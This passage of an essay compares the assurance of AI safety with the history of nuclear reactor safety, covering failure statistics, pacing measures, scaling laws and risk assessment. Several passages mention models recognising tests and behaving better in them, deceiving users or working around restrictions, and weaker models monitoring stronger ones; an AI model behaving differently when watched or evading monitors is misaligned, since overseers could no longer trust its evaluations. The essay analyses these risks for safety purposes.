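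To bring the ceiling down to one failure a day, a developer would need three billion prompts without a failure, which is only three days of traffic at that volume. But a person or another program would have to judge every answer, and subtly wrong medical advice is harder to spot than a reactor accident because it looks like any other answer.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before AI companies did. In the early 1990s, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight program that could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years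 to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait about 114 years.

Developers usually hope to do better than this by correcting faults as they find them, which is also the idea behind iterative alignment. Butler and Finelli tested this approach on data from an earlier experiment. A program failed on 98 percent of its inputs with one bug removed, and on fewer than 0.1 percent with six removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Early corrections bring large gains because the worst faults cause frequent failures, but later ones take far longer because the remaining faults hardly ever appear. Iterative alignment should follow the same pattern, so rapid progress against common failures is weak evidence of how soon a developer will find the rare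 ones.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a Bayesian route, in which people start with some belief about the failure rate and revise it as evidence comes in. If they begin by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is

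*t*/(*t* + *s*).

After 30 days without a serious incident, then, the chance of another 30 is even, and the chance of a clean year is about 8 percent. These starting estimates deliberately leave out any knowledge of the design. Engineers who understand why a design is safe can reasonably be more confident, but very little of that confidence comes from the 30 days. AI developers have less basis for such confidence because they cannot yet explain most of what happens inside their models.

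Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system that engineers could test to a very high standard. If a program acts only once a month and each simulated action takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They added that real programs seldom run so fast in testing, and that checking each result usually takes longer than producing it. The exception still matters for AI because some of the gravest decisions that people might hand to a model come up rarely. A developer could test the model on thousands of simulated versions of such a decision before it makes a real one, but the value of those tests would depend entirely on how closely the simulations resembled the real situation.

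### Are past and future trials alike?

All of these calculations assume that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones. The national total of 400 reactor-years included small and large plants, boiling and pressurized water reactors, and designs from several manufacturers. Walker describes the experience from the first commercial reactors as encouraging but "of limited application" to the larger ones that followed. The damaged unit at Three Mile Island had a capacity of about 900 MWe and had been in commercial service for three months. A cautious analyst might count a year at a small plant as a tenth of a year at a large one, but could not tell from the operating record whether the right fraction was a tenth, a half or zero.

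Analysts also had to decide which accidents to count. In October 1966, some of the fuel melted at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium. Including that accident would have meant starting the record with one failure. An analyst could reasonably have excluded it because sodium reactors differ from water reactors, but should then also have excluded Fermi 1's years of safe operation, and perhaps those of very small water reactors.

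The likeness breaks down faster with AI. A new model differs from its predecessor in ways that its developer did not choose and may not know about. The same model behaves differently once a customer connects it to email, a bank account or a laboratory robot, and its errors can then cause wrong payments as well as bad text. New users bring new requests, and hostile users change their methods as soon as a safeguard stops them. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than in service, so even a long, clean test record can be misleading.

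Even a very large number of tests can be a poor guide to failures when real use differs slightly from the tested conditions. The model in the example passed a million test prompts without a failure and receives a billion real prompts a day. If one real prompt in a thousand is of a kind that the testers never tried, the model receives a million such prompts a day. If it fails on 1 percent of them, it fails 10,000 times a day, more than three times the ceiling that the tests seemed to guarantee. Running ten million tests instead of one million would lower the ceiling on familiar prompts to 300 failures a day, but the model would still fail on 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The developer would therefore gain more from testing a few hundred unfamiliar prompts than from testing another nine million familiar ones.

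### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

The rule of three uses only whether the system failed in each trial. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to use more information. AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal a thousand times and a dangerous answer once. The researchers measured each prompt's chance of producing a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Even when a test set produces no failures, this measure can identify prompts that came close to causing one.

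They found that the worst prompt in a collection becomes worse in a fairly regular way as the collection grows. If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability of the worst of *n* prompts, then approximately

−ln *p*(*n*) = *An*^(−*d*),

where *A* and *d* are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. To see how this works, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.01 percent chance of producing a bad answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. Their negative logarithms are about 9.2 and 6.9, so the quantity falls by a quarter for each tenfold increase. Carried two steps further, the trend predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will have about a 2 percent chance, twenty times that of any prompt in the test.

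In the main experiment, the team chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, had a model write 100,000 requests about each, and checked forecasts from small samples against larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that is not ready. The team's method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, though a model's answers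 to such questions may not match what it does when it can act.

This method improves on counting failures because it lets a developer repair a weakness that no test has yet exposed, and because it treats near-failures as evidence, as nuclear engineers learned to do with small incidents. But the experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold beyond the test set, and going from a thousand tests to a billion prompts requires a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, though checking this directly is impractical. The method reduces the number of trials a developer needs, but it assumes that test prompts and real ones are of the same kind. They name adaptive attackers and new uses as cases where this assumption might fail.

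### Fast use and short generations

The case for optimism is that AI developers gain operating experience much faster than reactor operators did, since a popular model handles more situations in a day than the nuclear industry did in decades. Its developer can also collect the records in one place, whereas records of early reactor operation were scattered among many owners. Any failure that affects one user in a million will appear within hours. Some of this knowledge remains useful after a model is replaced, because developers keep old attacks as tests for new models, and successors built by similar methods often share their predecessors' weaknesses. If the rarest failures are also minor, or if safeguards contain them, a developer may learn nearly everything it needs in a model's first weeks of service.

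However, if a model stays at the frontier for only a few months, slow failures have little time to appear. If it writes a faulty program in March and the fault surfaces in October, its developer may already have released two successors trained partly on its work. AI is also shortening the time available. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. When models improve twice as fast, six months of experience with one model has to support twice as large a step to the next.

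The billions of prompts also consist mostly of homework, emails and routine code. Suppose companies let a model take a very consequential action, such as adjusting an electricity grid's controls, 100 times a month, and replace the model after six months. That gives 600 trials. If all go well, then by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. That is only a little better than the 1 in 130 for American reactors just before Three Mile Island, and each reactor trial was a whole year of operation rather than a single action. The next model starts with almost no trials, perhaps with wider powers because the clean record has made users more trusting.

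So AI companies can learn readily about common failures, but they are poorly placed to learn about the rare, grave ones that the reactor precedent concerns. Better rehearsals could help them learn about these rare failures, as could keeping each model in service longer before giving its successor more to do.

### Letting experience catch up

Nuclear regulators eventually tried something similar. In 1973 the AEC's Regulatory Guide 1.49 set a ceiling of 3,800 MWt, or nearly 1,300 MWe, on the reactors it would license. This was higher than the 1,100 MWe units vendors had sold during the 1960s, so it stopped reactors from getting larger without affecting most of the plants already under construction. Utilities could now learn to run their first 1,000 MWe units while the maximum size stayed fixed.

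It is unclear how much the ceiling achieved, because orders soon collapsed and hardly anyone still wanted to build a larger reactor. The ceiling also came about ten years after the Oyster Creek contract. If the AEC had set a ceiling of 500 or 600 MWe in 1965, it would have tested the argument from haste much better, but utilities would have lost the savings they expected from larger reactors.

The ceiling did have the advantage of applying equally to every American vendor, whereas an AI company that slows down alone may fall behind. Employees of the leading AI companies raised this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the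 US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, so that the option would exist if people needed it, but they did not ask for a pause. One copy of the statement has 1,171 signatures, and a slightly later count in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) is higher. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that companies should begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

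In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but against stopping it. He thinks a halt is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

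In the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage, where Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's parameters. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. He recommended that the law require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days.

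These measures slow different things, and they differ in what people can learn while they last.

| Measure | What it holds back | What people can learn meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| AEC ceiling of 1973 | Reactors above 3,800 MWt | How plants of about 1,000 MWe run in service |
| Four-month delay to releasing Mythos | General use of a finished model | How it performs in tests and restricted use |
| Delay of at least six weeks to pretraining | The main training of the next model | How current models behave in a further six weeks of service |
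| 14-day wait before research use | A new model's help in building successors | How the model behaves in other work |

The pretraining delay is the closest parallel to the AEC's ceiling, because the current generation stays in use while the next is on hold. Gaining operating experience was not Anthropic's main reason for the delay, however. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such work can make the next model safer even if developers learn nothing new from running the current one.

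The 14-day wait may yield less experience than it appears. A model serving a billion prompts a day would handle 14 billion in that time, enough to expose almost any common fault. But Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, so a new model may have far fewer users during those two weeks. It also won't be used for AI research, the use the rule is meant to delay, so operating experience of the model as a researcher can begin only on the fifteenth day. Tests can make up for some of the missing experience.

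Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates of how long such measures would delay AI progress, from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because much of the research leading to them continues in the meantime. Lifland considers this figure a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

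Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Both assessments can be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous systems arrive. The AEC never had to make that trade-off, because a utility in Ohio lost nothing when a foreign vendor built a larger reactor.

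Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how long it will take to learn enough. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei also supports cooperating with China on safety, but expects that companies can keep the risk very small with the right choices while development continues at a slower pace. Neither position follows from a count of trials. The rule of three gives the number of clean runs needed for a given level of confidence, but researchers can't use it to estimate how many years they will need to understand a system well enough to rely on fewer runs.

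## Predicting a larger system from a smaller one

Engineers need fewer trial runs if a theory connects the system they have run to the one they plan to build. In the 1960s, reactor designers had such a theory for some of what mattered in a large plant, and they relied on small experiments, computer models and wide safety margins for the rest. AI developers can forecast one property of a larger model fairly closely, but not the one people most need to know.

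### Decay heat

Physics served reactor engineers best in working out how much heat the fuel would produce after shutdown. Fission leaves a mixture of hundreds of radioactive species, some of which break down within seconds and others over many years. Each dies away at its own rate, but the heat from the whole mixture falls roughly as *τ*^(−1.2), where *τ* is the time since the fission. If a reactor ran at steady power for a time *T* and stopped a time *t* ago, its fuel contains fragments of every age between *t* and *t* + *T*. To add up their heat, one integrates *τ*^(−1.2) between those limits, which gives

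5[*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)].

The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a formula of this kind in 1948. With a constant taken from measurements and all times in seconds, engineers often write it as

*P*/*P*₀ ≈ 0.0622[*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)],

where *P* is the decay heat and *P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown. After a year at full power, *T* is about 31.6 million seconds and the second term is about 0.032. One second after shutdown, the decay heat is therefore 0.0622 × (1 − 0.032), or 6 percent of full power. After an hour the first term has fallen to 0.194, and the result is 1 percent.

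| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | 600 MWt core (about 200 MWe) | 3,300 MWt core (about 1,100 MWe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 36 MW | 200 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 6 MW | 33 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 2.7 MW | 15 MW |
| 10 days | 0.21% | 1.3 MW | 7 MW |

The formula is approximate, but the only design detail it requires is the plant's power, so an engineer in 1963 could use it for a reactor five times as large as any then running. The result also gives the minimum amount of water the emergency pumps must supply. An hour after shutdown, the smaller core can boil away about 10 tonnes of water an hour and the larger one more than 50.

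### Why the containment stopped being a sure barrier

If a designer puts the larger core in the same containment building, each square metre of wall has to remove 5.5 times as much decay heat. If the designer also makes the building 5.5 times as large by volume, its surface grows only about 3.1 times (5.5^(2/3)), so each square metre still has to remove about 1.8 times as much. The geometry that made large plants look cheap per kilowatt also made them harder to cool through their walls. Sprays and coolers inside the building can make up the difference, but only while they have power and water.

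In practice, manufacturers did not enlarge their containments even that much. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviewed designs for the AEC, recognized the danger and pressed the agency to set up Ergen's task force. According to Walker, the experts worried that molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then through the concrete under the building, a sequence nicknamed the "China syndrome". The fuel might also meet water and cause a steam explosion, or release substances that combined to cause a chemical explosion.

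When the group reported in October 1967, Oyster Creek was still two years from operation, so experts had found a serious weakness in large plants by calculation before any accident exposed it. Decay heat rises smoothly with a reactor's power, but above some power level, the containment building that engineers had trusted in any accident might fail. People who watched only the small plants would have seen no sign of this, because those plants' containments were adequate.

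The AEC could not use the calculation to estimate how probable a breach was. The calculation also came late, because by the end of that year utilities had ordered 55 reactors in three years. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted and the containment held. But operators eventually covered the core with water again, so the accident did not test the melt-through that worried Ergen's group.

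### Where the calculations ran out

Once the containment was in doubt, safety depended on emergency water reaching the core, which is much harder to predict than decay heat. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses within seconds and the water flashes into steam. Steam and water then push past each other through hot pipes and around thousands of fuel rods. Engineers knew the physical laws, but the outcome depended on details of the flow that nobody had measured in a plant and that computers of the time could model only crudely.

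The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to study such an accident in a small but real reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho. Weak management, a design change and a shortage of money delayed the project, and the agency diverted funds to a more advanced type of reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, while preparing for LOFT, researchers ran "semiscale" tests on an electrically heated imitation core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a power reactor's core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

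The result did not show that a full-sized plant would fail, because the channels in the test rig were quite unlike those in a reactor and small size itself distorts such a test. If engineers shrink every length in a plant to a quarter, the volume of water falls 64-fold but the area of hot metal only 16-fold, so each litre touches four times as much metal and boils more readily. The AEC's staff considered the results serious but not a sign that existing designs were basically wrong. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists were much less confident in those designs. The result still surprised the investigators, so engineers' methods for predicting a large accident had failed on a small and fairly simple one.

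The AEC first tried to settle the matter quietly. It withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and in June 1971 it issued interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. Critics called the criteria vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of their doubts. The agency then held hearings, which began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages.

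The final rule required designers to show that the fuel would survive even under pessimistic assumptions, so it did not depend on an accurate prediction. For example, they had to assume 20 percent more decay heat than the standard tables gave and show that the metal tubes around the fuel would still stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). According to *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of safety improvements at operating plants, the criteria were strict enough that some manufacturers redesigned their fuel and one utility closed an older plant instead of altering it.

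LOFT provided the missing measurements. *Seventies*, an undated history of the period's reactor safety research, recounts that engineers scaled LOFT's coolant volumes and flow areas by the ratio of its power (50 MWt) to that of a commercial plant (3,000 MWt). They ran its first large-break test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, fifteen years after the programme began and at least four years after the first 1,000 MWe units entered service. By the end of 1982 they had completed 43 tests, nuclear and non-nuclear. Researchers compared the results with computer models of both LOFT and a full-sized plant, and used the differences to improve the models. They also found that the 1973 rule was conservative, and they could now measure how conservative it was.

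The AEC's pessimistic assumptions worked, though they reduced reactor output. The AEC could write them only because physicists knew which changes would make a reactor more dangerous, such as more heat or less water. The assumptions dealt mainly with large pipe breaks, and LOFT's engineers added small breaks to their programme after Three Mile Island.

### What scaling laws predict

The scaling law is the closest thing AI developers have to the decay-heat formula. It relates a model's error in predicting text to the computing power used in training. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigned probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average error over a test set. If the loss is *L*, the geometric mean of the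 probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens is *e*^(−*L*).

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its internal code. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the abilities from a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The probabilities follow from the losses, assuming natural logarithms.

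| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving mathematical problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, some of which no existing test can measure |

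In OpenAI's table, ten percentage points separate a pleasant chatbot from a system that solves problems mathematicians had worked on for years. OpenAI could draw up most of the table only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

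A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task about 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a new ability arriving suddenly. Someone who knew the number of steps and the model's reliability on each could forecast the jump, but nobody knows either figure in advance for solving an open problem in mathematics or breaking into a well-defended computer network.

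Even the loss can leave its past trend. Recall that the scaling law is *L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*), where *C* is computing power and *E* is the floor. If *C* grows by a steady proportion *g* each year, the loss falls each year by approximately

*bg*(*L* − *E*),

which shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. An unchanged method with steady growth in computing power should therefore bring slower and slower gains. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found the opposite in OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. At the later one it takes less than a year.

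This doesn't refute the scaling law, because Cotra and Denain's lines show change over time, not with computing power. OpenAI may have known quite well what loss each model would reach before training it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the drop was catch-up and need not continue. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility of a measurement error, though Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this. Whatever the cause, an outsider who extended the old trend from February to November 2026 would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the fitted line fell by about 0.12.

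### Ability at a fixed loss

Loss also doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. By comparison, a reactor's decay heat cannot rise much while its power stays the same.

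One proposal would slow AI development by limiting how low a model's pretraining loss can go, much as the AEC capped reactors' heat output at 3,800 MWt in 1973. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies' models, the limit could at best cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the limit pushed companies to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

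The recent break in the loss trend does not appear in two indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis for this on 5 December 2026. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better may not be better by the same amount when it can write at length.

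The floor *E*, the part of text that no model could predict, is also unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's test would remove about 15 percent of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, but about 44 percent if it is 0.6. A graph of past losses looks the same in both cases, yet the second could plausibly bring a much larger change in ability.

Scaling laws are even less help in predicting dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. A model that predicts text well can predict both an honest answer and a convincing lie. Which one it gives a user depends largely on later training and on the situation. Two models with equal loss may therefore differ greatly in whether they deceive users, obey a harmful request or work around a restriction. In *An Alien Mind*, a September 2026 essay, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki expects the next few years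 to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and worries that no one is prepared for the consequences.

### Reading a model from the inside

If researchers could see how a model works, they might not need to infer its behaviour from its loss. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Much of it concerns neurons, units that each combine many numbers into one, called an activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so studying one alone may reveal little.

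In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, Kraus (2025) says the field has made commendable progress but modern chatbots are still fundamentally opaque. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can tell how a large model will behave by looking at the 500 billion numbers in it.

Even if researchers knew what every neuron does, they would still need to work out how the neurons act together to predict what a model will do. In 1970 reactor engineers knew the job of every pump and valve in the emergency cooling system, but the way steam and water behaved together in the semiscale tests surprised them. In a model, a choice such as whether to admit a mistake may depend on thousands of neurons acting over many steps. Researchers can also examine only models that have already been trained, and they cannot yet use a model's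 neurons to predict which neurons a larger model will form or how it will use them.

A convincing demonstration would resemble the decay-heat calculation. Researchers would study a small model, write down how they expect a larger one to behave in a situation nobody has tried, then train the larger one and check the prediction. Until they can do this regularly, interpretability is better suited to inspecting a finished model before release than to deciding whether it is safe to train the next one.

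### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the first reactor to argue that this gap is dangerous. They tell its story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide under the stands of a university stadium in Chicago. The pile had no steel vessel or containment building, and high school dropouts waiting for the draft did much of the stacking.

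Fermi knew that everything depended on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation of fissions for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last. Stray neutrons keep the pile at a steady level proportional to

1/(1 − *k*),

so it is 10 times the level of the stray neutrons alone when *k* is 0.9 and 100 times when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the level never settles and the reaction keeps growing. Somebody who had only watched smaller piles would have seen every one of them level off. With the theory, a physicist can measure the level as the pile grows, plot its inverse, and see where the line will reach zero, which is the size at which the reaction will sustain itself.

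On 2 December 1942 Fermi ordered the last control rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before Fermi shut the pile down. The factor *k* had reached 1.0006. At about 1.0065, the reaction would no longer have depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge some time after fission, and it would have grown too fast for anyone to stop. Fermi knew about that limit and stayed well below it.

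Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the Chicago reactor stayed safe because its builders understood it. Inspectors and rulebooks would have been little use if nobody had known why the bricks were getting warm. In their view, AI developers are scaling up models without a theory like Fermi's, and can't calculate where a model might go from useful to uncontrollable. They argue that disagreement among scientists about where that threshold lies is a reason to stop, not a reassurance.

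The contrast with scaling laws is fair. Fermi could connect a measurement on a harmless pile to a qualitative change that no one had seen. Researchers can also measure loss on smaller systems, but no one has a theory that connects a particular loss to a particular ability, let alone to a loss of control. The comparison is weaker as evidence that AI has a critical threshold, because physicists knew from theory that *k* = 1 was a threshold, while whether one exists for AI is part of the dispute.

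The two writers admit that Fermi could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. The writers also note that Fermi avoided many complications by running the pile at very low power. Commercial reactors have those complications. AI companies are also building products for heavy use, so their position is probably closer to that of the 1960s engineers than to Fermi's.

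### When the physics is known

Those engineers had Fermi's physics and two more decades of research. They could calculate *k*, decay heat and the strength of steel, but they did not know whether emergency cooling water would reach the core. Knowing the laws that govern a system's parts was not enough to predict how the whole system would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares's story therefore makes calculation look like better protection than it usually is.

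This helps AI developers less than it may seem to. If engineers with good physics missed so much, people without an equivalent theory should expect to miss more. But the reactor record also shows that people can manage a system without fully understanding it. The AEC made up for its ignorance about emergency cooling by using pessimistic assumptions, which its rulebooks required utilities to follow. Later experiments confirmed the margins. To do this, the agency still needed enough theory to know which assumptions were pessimistic.

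Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommend another nuclear practice for AI, defence in depth, with several layers of protection so that safety never rests on one. They reason that more powerful models may have dangerous abilities that developers would not have predicted from earlier versions. The containment buildings illustrate a weakness in this approach, which is that a layer can become less effective as the system behind it grows, even if the layer stays the same. For example, a developer that relied on a weaker model to monitor a stronger one would need to check with every new model that the monitor still catches what it used to.

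No one has yet found the AI equivalent of "assume 20 percent more heat". Developers can assume that an attacker is more skilled than any they have met, or that a model is trying to deceive them, and test whether their safeguards still hold. These assumptions are useful, but there is no agreed quantity to increase, so it is hard to know how much worse a future model could be than the tests assumed.

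### Copies, reruns and recordings

AI developers have one great advantage over Fermi and the AEC. They can copy a finished model exactly, put each copy in a different situation, and record every number it computes. If a copy does something alarming, they can go back to the point just before, change one sentence of the input, and run it again. Engineers at LOFT waited fifteen years for their first large-break test with nuclear fuel, and each test put a real reactor through an accident. An AI team can run thousands of simulated emergencies in an afternoon, using the model they plan to release rather than a scaled-down version.

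Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares AI training to natural selection, which gave humans tastes that no longer serve survival. In a review of the book, Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, add clever test cases, make changes, and use each generation of models to help make the next one safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Kraus reports, that a model people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could defeat them, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. They compare this to building a spacecraft for Mars and testing it only on Earth. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect the two situations to differ so sharply. If models become more powerful by small steps, each generation's tests should remain a fair guide to the next.

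The history of containment gives some support to both sides. Reactor power grew in steps, and an operator would not have noticed a change at any particular power level. Containment still went from dependable to doubtful, and experts discovered this by recalculating what it had to withstand. Gradual growth therefore gives developers a chance to notice a weakening safeguard, but only if they test it against the new model's full abilities. AI companies can run such tests much sooner than the AEC could.

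Testing copies of a model has a more awkward limit, because a copy may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their conduct from tests of their ability, often because something in the setting looks fake. A nuclear core cannot detect a test and change its behaviour. Full recordings of a model's activations may eventually solve this problem, if researchers learn to identify when the model believes it is being watched and can see what it does when that belief is absent. For now, researchers can only partly interpret these recordings.

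These advantages also begin only once a model exists, so they don't help a company predict what its next training run will produce. They do make that prediction less necessary, provided the company studies the finished model before giving it real power. A utility had spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars by the time it could examine a finished reactor, and was under great pressure to run it. An AI company can keep a finished model isolated for a few more weeks at far less cost, but it loses much of the opportunity to study the model first if it puts it to work on the company's own research the day training ends.

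## Estimating the risk of accidents that have not happened

By the early 1970s, no American light water plant in commercial service had melted its fuel, so nobody could estimate from experience how often that would happen. But pumps, valves and diesel generators failed fairly often, and engineers had records of those failures. Probabilistic risk assessment uses such records to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. An analyst traces each sequence of failures that could lead to the accident and combines the failure rates of the parts involved.

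The first full-scale example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). At the time, there were about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation to draw on. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length shows only that cores melt less often than about once in 67 reactor-years. The study instead used the failure rates of individual parts to estimate a rate of once in 20,000 reactor-years, about 300 times lower. Nearly all of the reassurance therefore came from calculation, which depended on how well the analysts understood how parts fail together.

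### Estimates before 1975

The NRC divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. According to the NRC's history of safety improvements, engineers in the 1960s had too little data and computing power to estimate how likely an accident was. They usually designed plants to withstand the worst accident that seemed credible, the sudden break of a large coolant pipe.

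The estimated death toll from a worst-case accident rose as reactors grew larger. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a 1957 government study put it at 3,400. An update in the mid-1960s raised this to perhaps 45,000 because the newer reactors held more radioactive material. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show that such an accident was extremely unlikely. One contractor, using the little operating data available, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The agency did not publish the update.

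Once experts doubted that containment would hold in a meltdown, the AEC had to argue that meltdowns would be very rare. In 1971 it put the chance of a major accident at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year and left such accidents out of its environmental reviews because it considered them not credible. The Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to support that claim with more than judgement.

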